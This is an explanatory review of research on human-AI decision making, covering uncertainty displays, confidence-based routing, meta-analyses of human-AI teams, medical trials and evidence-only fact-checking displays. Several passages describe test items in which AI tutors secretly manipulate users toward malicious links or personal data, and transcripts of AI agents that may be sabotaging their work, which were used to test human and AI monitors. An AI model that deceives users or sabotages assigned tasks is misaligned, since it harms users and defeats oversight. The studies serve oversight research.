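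Poelitz and colleagues' own experiment provides better evidence for the same concern. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges from a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks one and places it. Participants took the role of the describer and decided whether to accept each move or respond another way, such as undoing it or asking the AI to verify it. Most participants could not see the board. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

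| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description plus hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

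The researchers used the correct answers, which a real system would not have, to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People who saw these hedges distinguished right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty used the same wording but did much less good. Compared with the description alone, acceptance fell by about 18 points for right moves and 7 for wrong ones. These differences were not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the hedges did net harm, but there was no sign that they helped. The AI's confidence distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance in this experiment (AUROC 50%). About 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves.

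People also seemed to treat the absence of a hedge as reassurance. When the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves it failed to hedge, compared with 56% of the same moves when they saw only descriptions. This difference is small and could be chance, but it suggests a risk for any system that marks some answers as doubtful and misses others.

Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar trade-off. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

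### Marks on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

More detailed uncertainty could help people find the weak point in an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, most of them university graduates, on eight hard medical questions. The AI answered four correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw no uncertainty. A second saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure. The fourth saw individual words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

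None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Shading words increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, although a table in the paper lists the second increase as 11 points. People therefore trusted the AI more but were no better at telling when it was wrong.

Word probabilities reflect doubt about phrasing as well as doubt about facts, so the shading may have highlighted the wrong words. If only a few words are red, the rest of the answer may look as if it has been checked. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to verify, and others called it "visual noise".

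Marks may work better when they predict what the user needs to do. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues studied highlighting in AI-written code. According to Warren and colleagues' summary of this line of work, highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster, and they preferred it. Finishing faster doesn't mean catching more errors, but with edit predictions programmers at least know where to look.

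The three displays in the medical experiment also differed in how the researchers estimated the uncertainty and how they drew it. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that this reflects real products, since each level of detail needs its own method. But it means the experiment cannot separate the effect of marking words from that of using word probabilities or red shading. The researchers also did not calibrate the uncertainty figures, so better-calibrated figures might have produced different results.

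### What the person knows that the AI does not

Recognising that an answer is doubtful does not always help a person find a better one. Someone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is left with the right one, but if the question has four options, they still have three to choose from.

This may be why honest wording did not improve decisions in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Participants who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5 got 51% right, compared with the model's 52%. Decisions were no more accurate even when the wording matched the model's confidence. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Picking at random from the other three options would have been right about 20%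 of the time (61% divided by three), so people's choices were better than chance but less accurate than the model's.

Replacing the AI's answer generally improves accuracy only when the person is more likely than the AI to be right on that question. If the AI is 40% confident, a specialist has good reason to override it, but someone who would be right 30% of the time does not. That person may still have good reason to ask a specialist or look the answer up. Poelitz and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy. People followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

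The puzzle game was different because participants knew which piece they wanted and the AI had to guess. They could easily spot the error if it described a blue spiral when they wanted a pink one. When the AI hedged in the right places, it gave people a reason to use what they already knew.

Prediction sets, which list possible answers, may help for a similar reason. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes a trial with 450 people on three tasks, including identifying objects in photographs and emotions in text. For each task, 50 people worked without a list, 50 saw a list of fixed length and 50 saw a conformal list, which was longer when the model was less certain. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often. Fixed lists mostly improved accuracy over no list. People were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed lists on all three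 tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations.

Someone who can see the photograph may easily choose between a mug and a vase once the model has ruled out hundreds of other objects. A list of four drug doses would probably help a layperson much less. Conformal lists were shorter on average than the fixed ones, so the benefit may have come partly from having fewer options rather than from seeing the model's uncertainty. People with conformal lists were fastest on two tasks, but people without any list were fastest at labelling emotions, perhaps because reading the options took time.

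A prediction set can also mislead. If it contains the right answer 90% of the time, a person who never looks beyond it will be wrong in at least one case in ten, however much they know. Lowering the rate makes the sets smaller, but they leave out the right answer more often. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against using any single experiment to decide which rate or method works best for people in general. It also notes that researchers have concentrated on guaranteeing the rate, while the people using the sets may care more about their size or the consequences of a bad decision.

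### Whether checking is cheap

If people can easily check an answer, a confidence display may only need to tell them when it is worth checking. One chatbot user interviewed by Warren and colleagues said such a display would help them decide "how much research I should put in myself".

Checking answers took fairly little time in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. People without AI reported searching the internet for nearly every question, took about 1.6 minutes on each, and got 74% right. People who saw unhedged AI answers took about 2.1 minutes and got 64% right. They reported searching for only 19% of questions, so they had largely replaced a quicker and more accurate method with the AI. Hedges undid some of that harm. The ease of checking also helps explain why random hedges helped in this experiment while similarly poor hedges did not help in the puzzle game, where most participants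 could not look at the board.

Showing uncertainty can also discourage people from checking the AI's answers. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw the diagram of arguments clicked on links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty. They also searched less (25% compared with 34%). They agreed with the AI about as often, so they had not simply come to trust its verdicts more. They may have treated reading the diagram as a form of checking, even though the same AI produced all its arguments and figures. One participant saw no need to verify the answer because the AI had summarised "all key information".

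People who check answers can still get them wrong. One participant in that experiment reported carefully verifying answers by searching the web and feeling very confident in the results, but got only half of the questions right. In the puzzle game, by contrast, the precise description of the piece made checking almost effortless. The description included no statement of confidence, but it cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones nearly unchanged.

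### Learning what a system's confidence means

Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour, and participants usually did not find out after each question whether the AI had been right. With longer use, people may learn how to interpret a particular system. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people adjusted their interpretation of an AI's confidence through repeated experience. In their model, people update two things after each case, their overall trust in the AI and how strongly that trust rises and falls with its stated confidence. They learn more from some errors than from others.

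With enough practice, then, people might mentally correct for a system's overconfidence. Like any recalibration, this cannot help if the system assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers. People also need to find out when the AI was wrong. A programmer may learn this within minutes, when the code fails a test, while a radiologist may not learn for months or years that the software missed a cancer.

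## Sending uncertain cases to people, and whether the pair beats the AI alone

Confidence-based routing keeps the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is high and sends the case to a person when it is low, so people don't have to decide when to step in, as they do with a confidence display. If people are good at the cases they receive, the result may be complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either does alone.

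### How routing works

To set up routing, a developer needs held-out questions, the AI's answer and confidence for each, and people's answers to the same questions. The developer tries confidence thresholds from 0% to 100%, works out how accurate the combined answers would have been at each one, and picks the most accurate one. On a new case, the AI's answer stands if its confidence is at or above the threshold. Otherwise a person answers, and that answer is final.

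Suppose an AI is right on 800 of 1,000 cases. Its confidence is above the threshold on 800 cases, of which it gets 720 right, and below it on the other 200, of which it gets 80 right. If people get 110 of those 200 right, the combined total is 830, three percentage points better than the AI alone. If they get 80 right, routing changes nothing, and if they get 60 right, accuracy falls to 78%. In general,

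gain = share of cases referred × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on those cases)

which here gives 0.2 × (55% − 40%) = 3 points.

People's accuracy on the other 800 cases makes no difference. Someone who is right 60% of the time overall, below the AI's 80%, still helps if they are right on 55% of the referred cases. A specialist who is right 85% of the time overall does harm if they also find the AI's hard cases difficult and get most of them wrong.

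A good confidence figure helps because the cases referred to people are then ones on which the AI's accuracy is low. If the figure carried no information, the AI would be right on about 80% of the referred cases too, and people would have to beat that. But even a perfect detector of AI errors cannot make people right about those cases, so a routing rule can achieve at most the AI's own accuracy plus the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the person is right.

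### What experiments find on average

Most experiments don't route cases. People see the AI's answer on every case and then decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

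| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The pair tended to beat both only where people alone outperformed the AI alone. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

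One of the pooled papers shows this pattern in two tasks that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points worse than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

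The hotel reviews probably offered plenty of room for improvement. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, both would be wrong on about 12% of the reviews (0.27 × 0.45), so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 88%. The same calculation gives 95% for the birds. The people judging birds came fairly close to their limit, while those judging reviews fell far short of theirs.

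The results behind these averages vary very widely between experiments. The averages are also slightly biased against the combination, because the higher-scoring partner in each experiment probably owes some of its lead to luck. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that newer systems or better designs had solved the problem.

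*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up limited to generative AI, suggests otherwise. AI agents searched the literature, selected 420 papers and extracted the results. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). When the researchers removed outlying experiments, the second gap shrank to −0.20 but remained significant. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most of this literature cannot show whether adding a person improved on the AI's own performance.

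Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is encouraging for routing, which also divides the work. But the researchers treat the finding as exploratory because experiments with divided work may differ from the others in many ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate subtasks in advance.

### Doctors with AI against AI alone

Medical trials show a similar gap. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) found that doctors who could consult GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about cases than doctors with conventional resources, and that the model alone outscored both groups. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found that workflows designed for collaboration did improve diagnosis. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave difficult kidney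 cases to 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, and showed about half of the doctors suggestions from GPT-5 (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026).

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% (two workflows) | 90% |
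| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The GPT-4 figures are median scores from a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The figures for the trial by Everett and colleagues come from Bentegeac and colleagues. The trials used different cases and scoring, so the figures are mainly useful for comparisons within a row. Wider reviews also found no reliable advantage for the combination. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 studies, found that full complementarity was rare.

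In the kidney trial, the doctors lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice. They gave a diagnosis, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors switched to the right diagnosis in 85 of these and missed it in the other 93. This is underreliance, so an interface that made them more sceptical of the AI would probably have widened the gap.

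Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only 1 of 69 initially right responses became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appear to be all the initially right responses, including those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a wrong suggestion misleads someone. Doctors expecting suggestions were right 25% of the time on their first attempt, versus 37% for doctors who had no AI. Perhaps they tried less hard because they knew help was coming.

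All this evidence comes from written cases, in which someone has already gathered the relevant facts and there is a single diagnosis to find. An AI working alone in a clinic would have to get those facts from patients and records, and these trials did not compare AI with doctors on that task.

### When people can talk to the AI

The strongest counter-evidence comes from people talking with a chatbot. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right 71% of the time. Together they did better than GPT-4o alone. People also improved by an estimated 16 points when working with a weaker model that scored 39% alone, and they improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

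Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older dataset in which 1,621 people either worked alone or received fixed AI advice with explanations. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice were less accurate than people without it. One plausible reason is that people can question a doubtful step or add something the AI missed in a conversation, but can only accept or reject fixed advice.

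The two datasets used different tasks, people and AI systems, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of conversation. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. A person who can help a model that is right 71% of the time may add little to one that is right 98% of the time.

### Routing across nine kinds of question

Xu and colleagues tested routing on 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual search, long reading passages, puzzles and detecting deception. They recruited 420 people online who had experience evaluating AI but were not experts in the subjects. At least three people answered each question, and the researchers usually took the majority answer. Participants could search the web and consult AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI entirely, so the results for "people alone" may reflect some AI help.

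The researchers left 300 short factual questions out of the routing test because GPT-5-mini got 98% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the thresholds and tested them on the other 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of those, people on 49.9%, and the best routing rules on 69.3%.

That gain amounts to four more right answers in 952. One of the two best rules used the person's answer only if the AI's confidence was low and the person's was high. Under that rule, three of the four extra right answers were to search questions and one was to a graduate-level science question. A threshold on the AI's confidence alone did almost as well, at 69.2%. If the true gain was this small, the study had only about a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant result, so the four extra answers could easily be luck.

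People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Perfect routing would therefore have reached about 78% accuracy, and people could have corrected fewer than a third of the AI's errors even if the system had referred all of them. Actual routing achieved about a twentieth of the possible gain because the AI's confidence was similarly distributed over its right and wrong answers.

Results in an appendix complicate this explanation. On 191 questions from eight sources, the best confidence measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 81%. But this may again mostly reflect some sources being harder than others, which was little use for routing because the researchers set separate thresholds for most sources. On the deception questions, every confidence measure they tried had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance.

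The 191 questions were the ones the AI was least confident about within each source, so a router would send them to people first. On the 122 reserved for testing, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 35.2% of the time, so sending them all to people would have lowered accuracy. The reported percentages imply that only the AI was right on 22 questions and only the people on 19. Sending only those 19 to people would have raised accuracy to 53.3%, but low confidence alone could not identify them.

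#### Helping people with the referred questions

If people are not accurate enough on the referred cases, the system can try to help them. Xu and colleagues showed a new group the AI's two most likely answers to each low-confidence question, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

| | People unaided | People shown two answers | Change |
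|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| AI's own answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

Only the improvement on questions the AI got right was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people mostly gained by adopting right answers, and they call the pattern overreliance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong.

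Still, the error-catching rate rose slightly, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13. This is much better than in the mammography experiments, where wrong suggestions made readers far less accurate. The second suggestion may have helped because it was sometimes right when the AI's main answer was wrong, although people tended to favour whichever suggestion came first. The suggestions also misled people on 15 of the 191 questions, where both were wrong but most unaided people had found the right answer.

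The researchers also tried sending people only parts of a question. GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and passed those on which its confidence was below 80% to people. It then combined its own answers with theirs. On search questions that needed several separate facts, this method was 55% accurate, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI alone. Overall, however, its accuracy was 29.5%, lower than that of either people or the AI working alone.

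The method got all 17 deception questions wrong. In one, an AI tutor discussing gardening was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None of the subtasks was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the system never put that question to a person.

### Whether human review still adds accuracy

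The case against human review becomes stronger as AI improves. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *f* of its wrong answers, which is the error-catching rate, and replace a share *r* of its right answers with wrong ones. Review raises accuracy only if

(1 − *a*) × *f* > *a* × *r*

If an AI is 80% accurate, reviewers who correct 40% of its errors improve the results only if they change fewer than 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. At 95% accuracy the limit is about 2%, and at 99% it is 0.4%. Reviewers who helped with an older model can therefore do harm with a newer, more accurate one, even if their skill hasn't changed.

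Some writers on medicine think this point is close. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports the argument that within a few years AI could provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, and that doctors who oversee it might make care worse. epocrates, a medical information service, describes a similar article whose authors expect AI to work on its own in some clinical workflows by 2030. One of the four authors runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

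The experiments support a narrower version of this argument. When the AI is clearly better than people at a task that has a right answer, letting people see its output and make the final decision is usually less accurate than using the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues conclude much the same about unstructured review. They would instead give people specific jobs, such as defining the task, handling exceptions and checking work where errors have serious consequences.

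#### Errors that do not overlap

One reply is that a less accurate person can still catch errors that the AI misses. The data support this in principle, because a system that could find the 8.9% of questions that only people got right would make a large gain. In an earlier Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, routing cases to people did beat the AI alone.

Xu and colleagues also found that people and the AI made different kinds of mistakes. All 12 search questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, while the AI was better at chaining several facts together. In conversations with AI tutors with hidden aims, people noticed social manipulation, such as a tutor steering the talk towards a researcher's email address, and the AI detected technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as study material.

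These patterns suggest routing questions by kind instead of by confidence. But the researchers found them by reading only a few cases, whose results they already knew. Nobody yet knows whether a rule based on these patterns would improve accuracy on new questions.

#### Letting the system grade itself

Another reply is that confidence-based routing relies on the AI to report its own weaknesses. If the AI is confidently wrong, it keeps the case and nobody checks it. An AI checking other AI systems may also share their blind spots. The deception results support this concern. Confidence was useless for finding errors there, and when GPT-5-mini broke the tutor conversations into subtasks, it referred only 4% of them to people.

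People would not necessarily do better. On transcripts of AI agents that might be sabotaging their assigned work, people were right 42% of the time and GPT-5-mini 58%. About two-thirds of the full set were deceptive, so someone who called every transcript suspicious would probably have beaten both.

The answer key may partly explain this result. It classed a transcript as innocent if the agent had not completed its hidden task, so the transcripts classed as innocent presumably include some failed attempts at sabotage. A person who spotted such an attempt would have received no credit, and such labels could also make the AI's confidence look less informative than it was.

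A partial remedy is to also send people a random sample of the high-confidence answers. Even if their review corrected few errors, a careful check of the sample could show whether the AI's high confidence was still justified.

#### Questions of value

The remaining reply is that some decisions are not purely factual. Xu and colleagues argue that people must judge whether an AI's behaviour fits human intentions, especially in unfamiliar situations where the AI cannot reliably tell what people want. Their experiment does not test this, because it scored every response against an answer key. Accuracy on such questions, whether the AI's or people's, cannot settle who should decide what behaviour is acceptable.

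Whether average accuracy is the right target also depends on values. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in settings such as radiology and bail decisions, it may be worth involving people even if they lower average accuracy, as long as they prevent rare errors that do great harm.

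## Showing evidence in place of a verdict

A system that sends its uncertain cases to people can also help them with those cases. Showing them its answer is risky, because the answer is often wrong in these cases and people tend to adopt an answer they have seen. But the system may have done useful work before it reached the answer, such as finding the right document. An evidence-only display passes on that work by showing sources and quotations without the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence.

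### What a display can include

At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a fact-checking assistant whose output they could show in full or in part. To check a sentence, the assistant splits it into separate factual claims and searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each one. It then selects the most relevant quotations, explains what they imply, and gives a verdict on each claim. The sentence counts as accurate only if all its claims do. One example in the paper concerns whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C:

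| Layer | What it contains in the example |
|---|---|
| Search results | The assistant's queries, with the web pages and snippets that each one found |
| Evidence | Quotations with links: adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day, and 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg |
| Reasoning | An explanation that strawberries are a good source because of these two figures |
| Verdict | Accurate |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

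Someone who sees only the search results and quotations has to compare 40 with 58.8 themselves. If they also see the reasoning, they can read the comparison there, so they can often tell what the verdict is even when the display omits it.

### Evidence for and against each option

Evidence can be one-sided even without a verdict, since the system may have gathered mostly material that supports one answer. Tim Miller proposed a remedy called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). An evaluative system gives the evidence for and against each possible answer and recommends none of them. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for example, could see which of the patient's symptoms and test results support that diagnosis and which count against it, and the same for heart failure. A conventional system would name one diagnosis and justify it, leaving the doctor to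 accept or reject it.

Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, trace the proposal to earlier work that used the "weight of evidence", a measure of how strongly a finding favours a hypothesis. For a finding *e* and a hypothesis *h*,

weight of evidence = log [P(*e* if *h* is true) / P(*e* if *h* is false)]

In an invented example, a patient has either a bacterial or a viral infection. The patient tests positive on a test that is positive in 60% of bacterial cases and 15% of viral ones. A positive result is therefore four times as likely in a bacterial case, which gives it a weight of +2 in favour of a bacterial infection, using base-2 logarithms. The patient also has a symptom that occurs in 20% of bacterial cases and 40% of viral ones, which has a weight of −1. If the two findings are independent within each group of patients, the weights add up to +1, which doubles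 the odds of a bacterial infection. An evaluative display would show the +2 and the −1, and the doctor would combine them with how common each infection is and anything else they knew about the patient.

This leaves the conclusion to the doctor but gives them more to read and weigh. The system still has some influence over the outcome, because it selects the options and the findings listed with them.

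### The Google DeepMind experiment

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, checked each sentence 50 times. The researchers used its most common verdict as its answer and the share of checks that reached that verdict as its confidence.

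The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Online raters working without it were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Sending these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. In the routing test by Xu and colleagues, people were not more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low.

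The researchers then tested which display most helped people with the low-confidence sentences. They recruited separate groups for ten conditions, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different combinations of the assistant's layers, and one saw two opposed arguments. Raters could also do their own research online, and the displays carried warnings that the information might be misleading. The table shows individual accuracy in five of the conditions.

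| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

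(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row. A caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, which also fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.)

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict gave people the most help when the AI was right, but it lowered the rate at which they caught the AI's errors by about 16 points, which cancelled most of the benefit. Also showing the AI's confidence did not prevent this harm.

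Quotations may have been safe because "wrong" here refers only to the AI's verdict. The assistant could find the right web page but misread it, and a person who read the quotation might still get the answer right. Jain and colleagues did not score the quality of the evidence separately, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done if the quotations had been misleading.

The harm from the reasoning and verdict is better established than the benefit of quotations. That harm was large, and it appeared again when the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus did make unaided raters better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), so people who were trying harder were still misled by the fuller display. The overall benefit of quotations had a p-value of 0.023, which would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison.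 But the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group, and this result would not survive a standard correction for nine tests. Nor were quotations significantly better than most of the other displays. Among raters who could earn the bonus, those with quotations scored 72.4% and those without help 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

#### Why the AI's accuracy matters

When raters saw only quotations, without the AI's reasoning and verdict, they scored about 6.7 points lower if the AI was right and about 19 points higher if it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at every level of AI accuracy, the two displays would do equally well on average when the AI was right 19 / (19 + 6.7) = 74% of the time. Below that rate, quotations alone would be better. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the low-confidence sentences, so quotations alone had the advantage there.

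On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was correct about 92% of the time. At higher levels of confidence, people did better with some of the fuller displays than with quotations, as this calculation would predict. But the AI alone did better still, so there was little reason to ask people about those sentences. Routing and evidence-only displays therefore work well together, because routing selects the cases in which the AI's verdict is least useful to see.

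A designer may still prefer to leave out the verdict on easier cases if errors are harmful enough. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, this would make sense only if an uncaught error did more than about three times as much harm as a lost right answer.

### Opposed arguments

The display with two arguments comes from an AI safety proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Debate is meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do, since one debater can point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

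Jain and colleagues tested a simple version in which raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. Each had its own quotations, reasoning and verdict, and neither included a reply to the other. Raters were right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from working unaided but significantly worse than with quotations alone. The second argument seems to have removed both the harm that a single argument did when the AI was wrong and the help it gave when the AI was right.

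Raters may have ignored both arguments, which together were twice as long as the next longest display. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. The sentences were also a hard test for this method. The AI's confidence was at most 62%, meaning that at least 38% of its attempts had reached the opposite verdict, so the two arguments may have looked about equally strong.

Jain and colleagues reviewed earlier debate experiments and found that debate helped when the debaters knew something the judge did not, for instance because only they could read the passage being debated. Without that gap in knowledge, debate helped little, and extra rounds of argument added nothing. Raters in the fact-checking experiment could search the same web as the AI, so the gap was probably small.

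This was the closest the experiment came to evaluative AI, but Miller proposed presenting evidence without arguing for a verdict. A shorter, more neutral display might work better, since the two short suggestions that Xu and colleagues tested did raise accuracy.

### Routing with evidence, and what practice changed

Jain and colleagues combined evidence with routing by showing search results and quotations to 264 people and collecting several ratings for each sentence. The raters' majority answer was right on 84.5% of the 280 low-confidence sentences. Using those answers and the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided raters judged the low-confidence sentences and 87.7% for the AI alone. Across all 1,918 sentences, the best combination reduced the number of errors from about 236 for the AI alone to about 167.

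The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain from routing would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences. The comparison between 91.3% and 89.3% has a more serious problem. The unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, but people from every earlier round could take part in the round with quotations, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

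A later round with the same pool of raters suggests that practice helped a great deal. Unaided raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round.

| What practised raters saw | Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | No significant change | 90.5% |
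| The same, with reasoning and verdict | No significant change | 89.3% |
| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display made people significantly less accurate. Practised raters working unaided did about as well as the earlier raters had with quotations, which casts doubt on how much of the 91.3% was due to the evidence. But the later round collected fewer ratings per sentence, so its routing figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The raters' average performance may also have improved because the better ones kept coming back.

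Routing beat the AI alone in every row of this table. But the assistant ran on a 2024 model, and a newer one would probably get more of the 280 sentences right, which might leave people less to add.

A display can help beginners and do nothing for the same people a few months later. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" and suggest adapting the assistance as raters improve. They also suggest building assistants that teach raters to check facts, because better raters improved the results even without help.

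### Whether people read the evidence

In the DeepMind experiment, quotations appeared on the screen beside the sentence. Most chatbots instead give links, which people have to open. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a later study by several of the researchers behind the experiment on first-person hedges, tested links. It asked 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI system answered every question, so the links accompanied a verdict rather than replacing it, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

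| What came with the AI's answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Compared with the answer alone, sources improved accuracy in both columns. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. People caught about nine percentage points fewer of the AI's errors with sources and an explanation than with sources alone, so the explanation seems to have undone most of the sources' benefit. Even with sources alone, people missed about two thirds of the errors. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer unaided.

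People opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, depending on the condition, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Reading the sources probably helped, although people who opened them may also have already been more careful or doubtful.

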